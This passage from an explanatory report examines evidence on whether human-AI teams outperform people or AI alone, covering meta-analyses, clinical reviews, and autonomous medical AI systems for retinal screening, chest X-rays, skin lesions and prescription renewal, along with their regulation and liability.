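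The conversion isn't perfect, because g also depends on the length of the test, which ranged from 15 images to 500 across experiments. Luck affects scores more on a short test, so they spread out more and the same gap produces a smaller g. If people average 75% and their true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, a team that loses 3 points would have a g of about −0.25 with 15 images and −0.56 with 500.

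### When the AI was the stronger partner

The result depended most on which partner did better alone. The table gives g for the team compared separately with the better partner, people alone and the AI alone.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Team vs better partner | Team vs people | Team vs AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| AI stronger | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| People stronger | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
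| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creating | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| Simpler AI models | 107 | −0.59 | 0.58 | −0.32 |
| Deep learning | 198 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| Published in 2023 | 65 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation when the AI was stronger (interval −0.71 to −0.37). When people were stronger, adding the AI raised performance by nearly as much (interval 0.28 to 0.65), so those teams showed synergy on average.

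The overall average of −0.23 therefore depends on the mix of experiments. The AI was stronger in two-thirds of the comparisons. If it had been stronger in only half, the average would have been close to zero. As AI systems improve, they will be the stronger partner in more tasks, and the average could fall even if people don't get worse at working with them.

Across all the experiments, teams scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. When the AI was the weaker partner, teams outperformed it by enough to outweigh their losses elsewhere.

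Vaccaro and colleagues also compared decision tasks, where people choose from set options or give a number, with creative tasks, where they produce something open-ended such as text or an image. Teams performed worse than the better partner alone on decisions and seemed to perform better on creative work, although that gain was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant (p = 0.006). The researchers suggest that creative work combines inspiration, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI can do well.

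The table suggests a less encouraging explanation. Teams outperformed people by similar margins on both kinds of task, but they outperformed the AI by far more on creative work. The AI was therefore probably weaker relative to people on creative work than on decisions, and teams tend to do well when the AI is the weaker partner. The same explanation fits the better results with deep learning and in later years, so those results may not reflect better teamwork. If the explanation is right, the advantage of creative work could disappear as AI gets better at writing and drawing. The regressions tested one factor at a time, so they can't separate the effect of task type from that of the partners' relative strength.

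Other features mattered less than researchers had expected. Results were no better when people saw the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. Experts also did no better than non-experts when the researchers compared each team with the better of its two partners working alone.

### The second meta-analysis, on generative AI

The first meta-analysis stopped at June 2023, so it mostly covered image classifiers and prediction models. In the second, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI teams scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone (interval 0.45 to 0.61), but 0.35 lower than the better of the human or AI alone (interval −0.52 to −0.18).

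The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. Eight of the 54 had unusually extreme results. Without them, the loss shrinks to 0.20 but remains significant (p = 0.004).

The loss was 0.23 in the first meta-analysis and 0.35 in the newer one, but this doesn't show that teams have got worse. The intervals overlap heavily, and removing the outliers brings the newer figure slightly below the older one. The agreement between the two meta-analyses is good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to one set of studies, though weaker than an independent replication would be, because the same researchers used nearly the same statistical method in both.

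The two averages from 2026 also describe different experiments. In the first meta-analysis, every experiment had all three arms. The second compares teams with people alone in 451 experiments and with the better partner in 54. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when they suspect it will win, in which case those 54 would exaggerate how often teams lose. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may differ systematically from the rest.

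Publication bias may also have inflated the estimated benefit over people alone. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can happen when researchers publish small studies only if they find an effect. The comparison with the better partner showed no clear sign of this bias.

### A review carried out by AI agents

AI agents did most of the work in AutoAnalysis. The researchers registered the rules in advance, then built a system that repeats the whole review on a schedule as new papers appear:

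1. The researchers assembled 1,759 records from two databases and 12 earlier reviews.
2. An agent followed citations forwards and backwards from every paper that qualified, which produced 15,495 records.
3. A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403.
4. A reviewing agent read the full papers and kept 420.
5. An extracting agent recorded the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes, along with features of each experiment such as the type of task.

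OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did the screening, and GPT-6 Astra read the papers and extracted the numbers. As a check, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 repeated 30 decisions at each of the last three steps. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-paper decisions, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers it checked.

The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents rejected most papers. Two screeners who each kept a random 16% of the records would agree about 74% of the time. The disagreements over full papers are more reassuring, because they came from cases where the checking agent couldn't get the text. The check of the extracted numbers found no errors in 30 papers, but as many as one paper in ten could still contain errors.

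The researchers also checked 30 papers at each step themselves. They call this a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability, and note that models from different companies may make the same mistakes. Small random errors in the extracted numbers would mostly add noise, but a systematic mistake, such as misidentifying the AI-alone condition, could distort the results more because only 54 experiments include that condition.

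Both meta-analyses exclude preprints, which keeps out some weak studies but makes the evidence old. The Oxford study of symptom checking, for example, tested chatbots in 2024 but did not appear in a journal until 2026. Many of the experiments in AutoAnalysis must have used models much weaker than the ones that reviewed the papers. The 2026 average is therefore weak evidence of how well teams perform with the best current systems.

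### Dividing the work

In most of the experiments in the first meta-analysis, the person and the AI each did the whole task and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned them different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues describe all three:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it was using to assess a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was 93% accurate, compared with 87% for the AI without feedback and 75% for the therapists.
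- An AI classified the images on which it expected to be more reliable than a person and passed the rest to people. Together they got 84% right, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
- An AI wrote summaries of posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote by themselves (5.8).

In the two successful experiments, nobody reviewed the AI's final answers. But three experiments are too few to establish a rule, and the interval around the average gain of 0.22 includes zero (−0.42 to 0.87).

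AutoAnalysis also found that human-AI teams had better results in experiments that divided the work than in the others, relative to both people alone (p = 0.005) and the better partner alone (p = 0.031). This fits the chest X-ray simulation, in which delegation worked better than showing radiologists every prediction.

However, the second of these results could easily be a fluke, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. In a dozen independent tests of features that make no difference, there is a 46% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. The experiments also weren't randomly assigned to divide the work. Researchers probably divide it when a task splits neatly into parts that suit each partner, and a team might do well on such a task however it was organised. Doing better on average than other teams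 also doesn't necessarily mean that these teams beat the better partner working alone.

In the 2026 data, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers (p = 0.002), but the first meta-analysis found no such effect. Chatbots may give more useful explanations than older systems did, or experiments with explanations may have differed in some other way.

### Reviews of clinical studies

Reviews limited to medicine reach similar but less precise conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely did better than both the clinician and the AI working alone.

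Liu and colleagues found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement before seeing the output. Similarly, in the trial with a custom version of GPT-4, physicians scored slightly higher when the AI answered first. Clinicians who have already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it. But that reluctance would be useful when the AI is wrong, so the better order probably depends on how accurate the AI is.

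Junior clinicians also gained more than senior ones, which makes sense if they had more to learn from the AI. But in the chest X-ray experiment, weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more. Grouping people by seniority at least avoids mistaking bad luck on the unaided cases for a lack of skill.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 2025 and found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria. They could pool just two or three for each outcome:

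| Outcome | Studies | Effect of adding the AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as high | 0.08 to 32.74 |
| Combined diagnosis and management scores | 2 | 4.88 points higher | 0.65 to 9.12 |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | −4.18 to 4.97 |

The estimate for accuracy is almost useless because its interval is so wide. Clinicians with AI could be right anywhere from a twelfth as often as clinicians without it to 33 times as often. The improvement in combined scores is significant, but the researchers' prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Two studies are too few to show how much results vary from one setting to another.

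In studies that also tested the AI alone, teams did not always outperform it. Wang and colleagues also found that clinical documents improved in quality, but factual error rates remained high, at about 26% to 36%, which undermined the gain.

These conclusions are more negative than those of most individual studies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, reports that most found benefits for human-AI teams, particularly in diagnosis. Both findings can be true if the benefit is over clinicians working without AI. The studies usually measured performance on a single task over a short period, so even that benefit may not reach patients.

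### A bias in choosing the better partner

Comparing a team with the better of its two partners makes the team look slightly worse than it is. Researchers don't know which partner is truly better, so they use the one with the higher average in the experiment, and that average is more likely to have been raised by luck.

Suppose people and the AI are equally good, and each has 50 scores. In units of the standard deviation, each average then has a standard error of 1/√50, or 0.14. Chance will put one of the two averages ahead, and that one becomes the baseline. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the higher of the two will on average exceed the true value by:

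0.14 / √π ≈ 0.08

A team exactly as good as each partner alone would therefore get an average g of −0.08 instead of zero. With 20 scores in each arm, the bias rises to 0.13. With 50 people and an AI that always gives the same answers, only the people's average varies, and the bias falls to about 0.06.

The bias shrinks quickly when one partner is clearly better, because chance is then unlikely to change which one scores higher. With 50 scores in each arm, the bias falls to about 0.02 when the true difference is 0.2, and is negligible when the difference is 0.5.

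Neither meta-analysis describes a correction for this bias, but it can't explain much of the average loss. To turn a true average of zero into the −0.20 that AutoAnalysis gives without outliers, every experiment would need two equally good partners and only about eight scores in each arm. The bias also affects experiments in which people were stronger, so the gain of 0.46 there is probably a slight underestimate. It matters more in a single small experiment with closely matched partners, where it could account for all of a modest loss. Researchers could avoid it by using half the cases to decide which partner is better and the other half to compare that partner with the team.

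### Which tasks get into the average

A more serious objection is that researchers tend to study tasks AI does well. A reviewer raised it in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the first meta-analysis. The reviewer argued that as AI improves, teams will rarely beat the better partner working alone, but people will still supervise AI because an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system.

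Vaccaro and colleagues first submitted a much smaller paper, with 25 studies and some experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3. When revising it, they dropped those experiments, expanded the review and added a discussion of measures that give more weight to serious errors. The discussion offers good advice for future studies, but the review's averages still treat errors as the original experiments did. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that laboratory tasks may not represent how people use AI elsewhere.

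To be included, a task also had to be one that researchers could score and that people and the AI could each attempt alone. This excludes tasks that neither can do without the other, where a team would have its clearest advantage. In the first meta-analysis, 336 of the 370 effect sizes came from decision tasks. For 65 effect sizes, the "AI" was a mock system whose accuracy the researchers could set, like the one in the hotel-review experiment. AutoAnalysis excludes mock systems.

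The averages also mix different kinds of performance. Both meta-analyses count completion time as an outcome and score faster work as better. An AI that answers in seconds will nearly always beat a team on speed, so these comparisons lower the average for teams without showing that the person made the answer worse.

Comparing a team with people on accuracy alone can miss a benefit. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study in which teams choosing cancer patients for trials were no more accurate than people checking records by hand but took much less time. Ferrario and colleagues argue for reporting more than relative accuracy, including whether a team's performance stays stable when its AI system is updated.

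### How many teams beat both partners

Many teams can succeed even when the average effect is negative. In the first meta-analysis, 315 effect sizes came from decision tasks scored by accuracy. The team beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of these, or 44%. It beat the AI alone in 165, or 52%. Some of these wins and losses will be due to chance.

Statisticians measure the disagreement between studies with I², the share of the variation in results that sampling error can't explain. For the comparison between the team and its better partner alone, I² was 97.7% in the first meta-analysis and 93.8% in the second. A high I² shows that the true effects differ, but it doesn't measure how much, because it also rises when studies are more precise.

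The estimated spread of the true effects is more informative. In the first meta-analysis, their standard deviation was about 1.09, nearly five times the average loss. On the test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would lose 2.3 points, but gains or losses of 10 points would be common. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 42% are positive, close to the share observed on decision tasks. Even in experiments where the AI was stronger, the same calculation suggests that roughly a third of teams would beat the AI. That estimate is rough because a few very large losses could make the spread look wider than it is for most teams.

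About three-quarters of the variation was between experiments rather than between conditions or measures within the same experiment. The choice of task, people and AI system therefore seems to have mattered more than changes researchers made within an experiment, such as adding an explanation.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several people and several AI systems produced the most reliable diagnoses of written cases. People and AI made different kinds of mistakes, so each could compensate for the other. This is consistent with the prostate study, in which several radiologists using AI together outperformed the AI, although the average radiologist using it did not.

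Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation. A hospital therefore can't use the pooled average to predict whether its own doctors would improve on a particular system. It would need to test the doctors, the system and the two together on its own cases.

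## Medical AI that reports results without a clinician's review

A few medical AI systems already give results that no clinician reviews first. One screens people with diabetes for eye disease, another reports normal chest X-rays, and a third discharges patients with harmless skin lesions. A pilot in Utah is preparing a fourth to renew prescriptions. Each makes one narrow decision and passes the remaining cases to a person.

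| System | What it decides alone | What it passes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) | Whether someone with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist | Patients who need a specialist |
| ChestLink | That a chest X-ray is normal | Every other X-ray |
| DERM | That a skin lesion is benign | Possible cancers and pre-cancers |
| Doctronic (planned) | That a patient can renew an existing prescription | Cases with complications or missing tests |

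To be approved, the first three systems had to perform well when compared with expert diagnoses. They did not have to outperform clinicians using the same AI, so their approval is not evidence that AI alone outperforms a human-AI team.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find the condition early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend. LumineticsCore lets primary care clinics test for it themselves. A staff member takes four photographs of the retinas, and the software checks within seconds whether they are good enough. A second algorithm uses signs such as small haemorrhages to detect whether the patient has more than mild disease.

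*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites, where existing staff photographed their retinas after four hours of training. Expert photographers took a second set of images covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded those.

Among the 819 people with complete results, the AI flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it cleared, was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both estimates exceeded the targets the researchers had discussed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity,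 although the true sensitivity could be below 85%. The system flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. It could not give a result for another 33 people because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had more than mild disease.

An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues think the drop came partly from the tougher standard. In the laboratory test, experts graded the same photographs as the AI, so disease that the photographs did not show was not counted as a miss.

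In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. This suggests that the AI was better than ophthalmologists at detecting the disease, but those studies involved different patients. The trial also had no arm in which an ophthalmologist reviewed the AI's results, so it can't show whether a review would have found some of the 25 people the AI missed or sent more healthy people to a specialist.

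In April 2018, the FDA authorised the system for adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The review describes the system's role as deciding who needs a specialist rather than making a final diagnosis.

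For many of these patients, the alternative to AI alone is no examination. Suppose 100 people have the disease and only half of them go to an eye specialist. Even a perfect specialist would find only 50 cases, while a system with 87% sensitivity would find 87 if everyone took the test at their usual clinic. In the randomised trial ACCESS, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. That is good evidence of better access to screening, but screening protects sight only if people who need treatment get it.

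A specialist might also notice other diseases. In the pivotal trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the AI did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. The system was not meant to detect glaucoma, but a patient told that the eye test was clear may not realise that.

Newer retinal systems have followed the same route. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compared a system called AEYE-DS with a reading centre's experts in three trials with more than 1,200 patients. Many of the researchers work for the manufacturer of AEYE-DS. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study of LumineticsGo, a version of LumineticsCore for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph per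 eye. The company behind LumineticsCore funded the study.

### Reporting only normal chest X-rays

ChestLink writes the final report for an X-ray only if it is highly confident that the image is normal. It doesn't diagnose disease, and radiologists read the remaining X-rays. Its developer, Oxipit, now belongs to the imaging firm Sectra, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

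Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial system on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Morton (2023), in *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, identifies the system as ChestLink. Three chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal. The AI flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal ones (99.1%) and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones (28.0%). It would therefore have reported 130 X-rays as normal, ten of which were abnormal, including one with a critical finding.

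The hospital radiologists' original reports identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. But sensitivity alone makes a system that passes most cases to someone else look better than it is, since software that called every X-ray abnormal would score 100%. The hospital radiologists may also have left out old or unimportant findings because the patient's doctor didn't need to know about them.

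Oxipit advertises that ChestLink can automate up to 40% of chest X-ray work with over 99.9% sensitivity. In the Danish hospitals, it would have signed off 8.5%. That share would be higher in a healthier group of patients, but at a specificity of 28%, ChestLink would clear only 28% of X-rays even if all were normal. To reach 40%, it would have to clear a larger share of normal X-rays than it did in Denmark. That may be possible in places such as Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania. The clinic uses ChestLink for employees' and drivers' check-ups, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*.

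### Choosing a threshold

A sensitivity of 99% means that the AI flags 99% of abnormal X-rays, not that 99% of its reports are right. If a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, 600 of them abnormal, a system with 99% sensitivity and 30% specificity would call 126 of them normal, and 6 of those 126, or about 5%, would actually be abnormal.

- Of the 600 abnormal X-rays, the AI sends 594 to a radiologist and signs off 6 as normal.
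- Of the 400 normal X-rays, it signs off 120 and sends 280 to a radiologist.

The AI signs off 126 X-rays, and 6 of those reports are wrong, or 4.8%. If *p* is the share of X-rays that are abnormal, the share of wrong reports is:

*p*(1 − sensitivity) / [*p*(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

In a check-up clinic where only 50 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, the same system would sign off about 285, and about 0.2% of its reports would be wrong. A threshold that is safe for one group of patients may therefore be unsafe for another.

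AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports that Plesner's group has also tested an AI tool at three thresholds. The first two columns of the table give the measured results, and the other columns apply those results to the same hospital, where 600 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal.

| Abnormal X-rays missed (%) | Normal X-rays cleared (%) | X-rays signed off | Wrong reports | Wrong reports (%) |
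|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.5 | 99 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 47.1 | 194 | 6 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 223 | 12 | 5.4 |

For each additional miss, the AI clears about 17 more normal X-rays when moved from the first threshold to the second, but fewer than four more when moved from the second to the third.

Plesner told AuntMinnie that the AI's mistakes were on average potentially more severe than radiologists' mistakes, probably because radiologists consider the patient's situation when they interpret an image. When the researchers set the AI to about the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, it missed more critical findings than the reports did.

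The result also depends on what counts as a miss. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a different system, made by Annalise, in the background at five NHS hospital sites for a year. It called 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal. The radiologists' reports disagreed about 6% of those, or roughly 750. After the researchers removed 412 errors that their software had made in reading the reports, experts reviewed the remaining disagreements and judged that 31 were clinically significant misses. That is 0.05% of all the X-rays, which is the miss rate Storey and colleagues report, but 0.25%, or one in 400, of those the AI called normal. The count of 31 is a minimum because it leaves out anything that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked.

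### Discharging patients with harmless skin lesions

In the UK, only about 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer. DERM, an AI system from Skin Analytics, is meant to take some of the patients without cancer off the urgent pathway before they see a dermatologist. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying attachment, and DERM gives it one of seven labels. If the lesion has features of more than one type, DERM assigns the most serious. A patient with a benign label leaves the urgent pathway with advice about what to watch for. A dermatologist reviews the photographs of anything that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. About a quarter of lesions are unsuitable for DERM, including those under hair or on the palms and soles.

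The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, approved DERM for three years on the condition that its manufacturer gathers more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) requires a health professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin, because DERM's studies included very few such patients. For other patients, NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that hospitals start by having a clinician do a second read, then use DERM autonomously once they are confident in how it works locally. NICE reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

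NICE considered two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists. In one, DERM caught 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97.0%. In the other, DERM caught 96.0% and dermatologists who saw patients in person caught 93.8%. However, DERM cleared only 45.0% of the harmless lesions in that study, while the dermatologists cleared 77.4%. Neither study tested whether DERM was equivalent to the dermatologists.

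NICE's guidance also includes an estimate of how much human review adds, which is missing from the evidence for the other systems. If DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, human review could raise that to about 98%. But at two NHS hospitals, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM had recommended, and most of those patients can't have had cancer.

Suppose DERM assesses 1,000 patients, 60 of whom have cancer. Alone, it would wrongly discharge 3 of the 60, and a second read would reduce that to about 1. At the specificity measured in those two hospitals, roughly 72%, DERM would also correctly discharge about 677 of the 940 patients without cancer. Reviewers who overturned 40% to 50% of all discharges would keep about 270 to 340 of these patients on the urgent pathway, or 150 to 190 for each extra cancer they caught. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read, so reviewing every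 discharge would cost about £6,400 per extra cancer caught, excluding the additional appointments. These estimates are rough because the inputs come from different groups of patients.

Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, found a much higher yield from human review. They followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in north-west England, where dermatologists checked every planned discharge. Dermatologists remotely reviewed 311 cases in which DERM had suggested a diagnosis. They discharged 231 of these patients and sent 80 to a clinic, where doctors found four cancers that DERM had labelled benign, or one for every 20 clinic visits.

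The four cancers make up 1.3% of the 311 cases, but with so few cancers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.3%. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and the other was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread. Nobody knows how many of the 231 patients whom the reviewers discharged had cancer. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature.

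Their study also shows how easily a comparison with doctors can mislead. Among lesions that went to biopsy, DERM flagged 95.3% of the cancers, while dermatologists named cancer as their leading diagnosis in 88.5%. But the dermatologists had suspected cancer enough to order all of those biopsies, so they would not have missed the other 11.5%.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes an agreement between the state and Doctronic, a health technology company, to use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. A patient confirms that they are in Utah and answers clinical questions, and the system checks their prescription history. It then sends the prescription to a pharmacy if a renewal seems appropriate, or refers the patient to a physician if not. The pilot covers 190 common medicines but excludes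 injectables and drugs for pain or ADHD. The system can't start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

Physicians are reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which renewals in that class will go ahead without review. This is a reasonable way to find common errors, but it can easily miss rare ones. If physicians found none that were dangerous among the 250, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence).

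TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) summarises the results Utah published from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, physicians would therefore want more information on about 65 of the 720 recommended renewals and consider about 87 of the 280 referrals unnecessary.

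These results come from a human-AI team, because a physician reviewed every recommendation. They also measure the physicians' agreement with the AI rather than its accuracy. The physicians judged each case from information the AI had collected, and they may sometimes have accepted a recommendation without checking it properly. The published figures don't include the results of the laboratory tests they requested, so it's unclear whether the tests were normal and only delayed a safe renewal, or were abnormal and may have prevented harm.

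Doctronic told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company did the comparison itself, and planning urgent care treatment is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a medicine.

In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, saying it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, which doesn't address the objection for the planned autonomous phase, only for the first phase.

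### Why approval doesn't show that AI alone beats a team

Regulators assess whether a device is safe and effective enough for a particular use. Developers can test this by comparing the device with a reference standard, such as a biopsy or a panel of specialists, and sometimes with unaided clinicians. They don't have to test a human-AI team, so their results don't show whether human review would help.

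A randomised trial could measure this directly. For DERM, researchers could assign half of the patients to autonomous use and half to a second read, then follow both groups long enough for missed cancers to appear. The trial would need to be very large. If 6% of patients have cancer and a second read raises sensitivity from 95% to 98%, the two groups would differ by fewer than two missed cancers per 1,000 patients.

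No one has run such a trial yet, and the best available evidence on DERM is mixed. A clinician's review finds some cancers that the AI would miss, but it also keeps many healthy people on the urgent pathway. There is even less evidence about review for retinal screening and normal chest X-rays. Developers automated these decisions mainly because specialists are scarce, which can be a good reason even if a specialist's review would make the results more accurate.

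### Finding errors after release

Mistakes are hard to notice when AI alone reports chest X-rays, as with mammograms that nobody reads. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, warn that performance can also drift when a hospital changes its equipment or treats different patients. A manufacturer can recall a faulty system only after someone notices the fault, and they doubt that voluntary error reports would be enough, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

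Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has cleared. At the rate in the NHS background test, one significant miss per 400 cleared X-rays, an audit of 1,000 would find two or three. If the error rate doubled, the audit would find about five, but it would also find five or more about one time in nine if the rate hadn't changed. A hospital might therefore need to audit several thousand X-rays to detect a doubling, which would use up some of the time the AI saves. Trainees could do some of this reading, since they need practice with normal X-rays.

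Skin lesions are harder to audit because patients with a benign label usually don't have a biopsy. The decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome, as it does when a judge keeps a defendant in jail. A missed cancer may be found only when the patient returns with a larger lesion. NHS England has asked hospitals to share data with Skin Analytics to help produce the evidence NICE wants, and says it will set up an independent group to oversee this.

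Evidence about one version of an AI system may also not apply to the next. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reported on 14,500 DERM cases from two hospitals. In a commentary, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) note that Skin Analytics modified the algorithm partway through, so earlier and later patients did not get the same test.

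### Who is liable and who pays

When a clinician reviews an AI system's output, the manufacturer's instructions usually make the clinician responsible for the decision. Nash and colleagues say it is difficult to see how this could apply when no clinician is involved. Some people would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital, and the UK has no established framework for deciding which it should be.

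The company behind LumineticsCore accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. But Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, argues that Doctronic's contract with Utah leaves the company's accountability to injured patients unclear. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received.

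Payment is also inconsistent. American clinics have had a billing code for autonomous retinal screening since 2021. The NHS pays £30 per referral for DERM, plus £8.20 if its own staff review the case remotely. Patients in Utah pay Doctronic $4 per renewal, a fee the company describes as temporary. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) that regulation, liability and payment must all be resolved before autonomous AI can spread widely, and that "none of them are set up". Retinal screening is a partial exception, since it has an authorised device, a manufacturer that accepts liability and a billing code.

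### The rules in the UK, the EU and the US

British regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off the report on every X-ray. Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting of X-rays is currently illegal in the UK, however accurate the system is. The same regulations cover mammograms, so a screening programme couldn't let AI clear them alone either. Skin photographs involve no radiation, so DERM can discharge patients without a clinician's review, while ChestLink can't issue X-ray reports without one.

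In the EU, a medical device needs a CE mark, which certifies that it meets safety and performance requirements for its stated use. ChestLink is certified for autonomous use in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class. DERM is in Class III, the highest, and Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes it as authorised to make decisions about skin cancer "without oversight". A CE mark covers the product, but a hospital must also follow laws on who may sign a report and how it may use patients' data. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, gives people rights against fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Nash and colleagues think hospitals would have to let patients opt out of autonomous reporting.

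In the US, the FDA regulates medical devices and the states regulate the practice of medicine, so an AI system that makes clinical decisions could fall under both. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its rules on decision-support software, so more products can reach the market without its review. But the exemption covers software that supports a health professional's decision, as Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* explains, so it doesn't cover a system that makes the decision instead.

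Utah's pilot has nevertheless gone ahead without FDA authorisation. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic, whose system will decide whether people keep taking their medicines, could begin with a state agreement and a company review of 500 cases, whereas LumineticsCore needed a trial with 900 people before it could be used to refer patients to a specialist.

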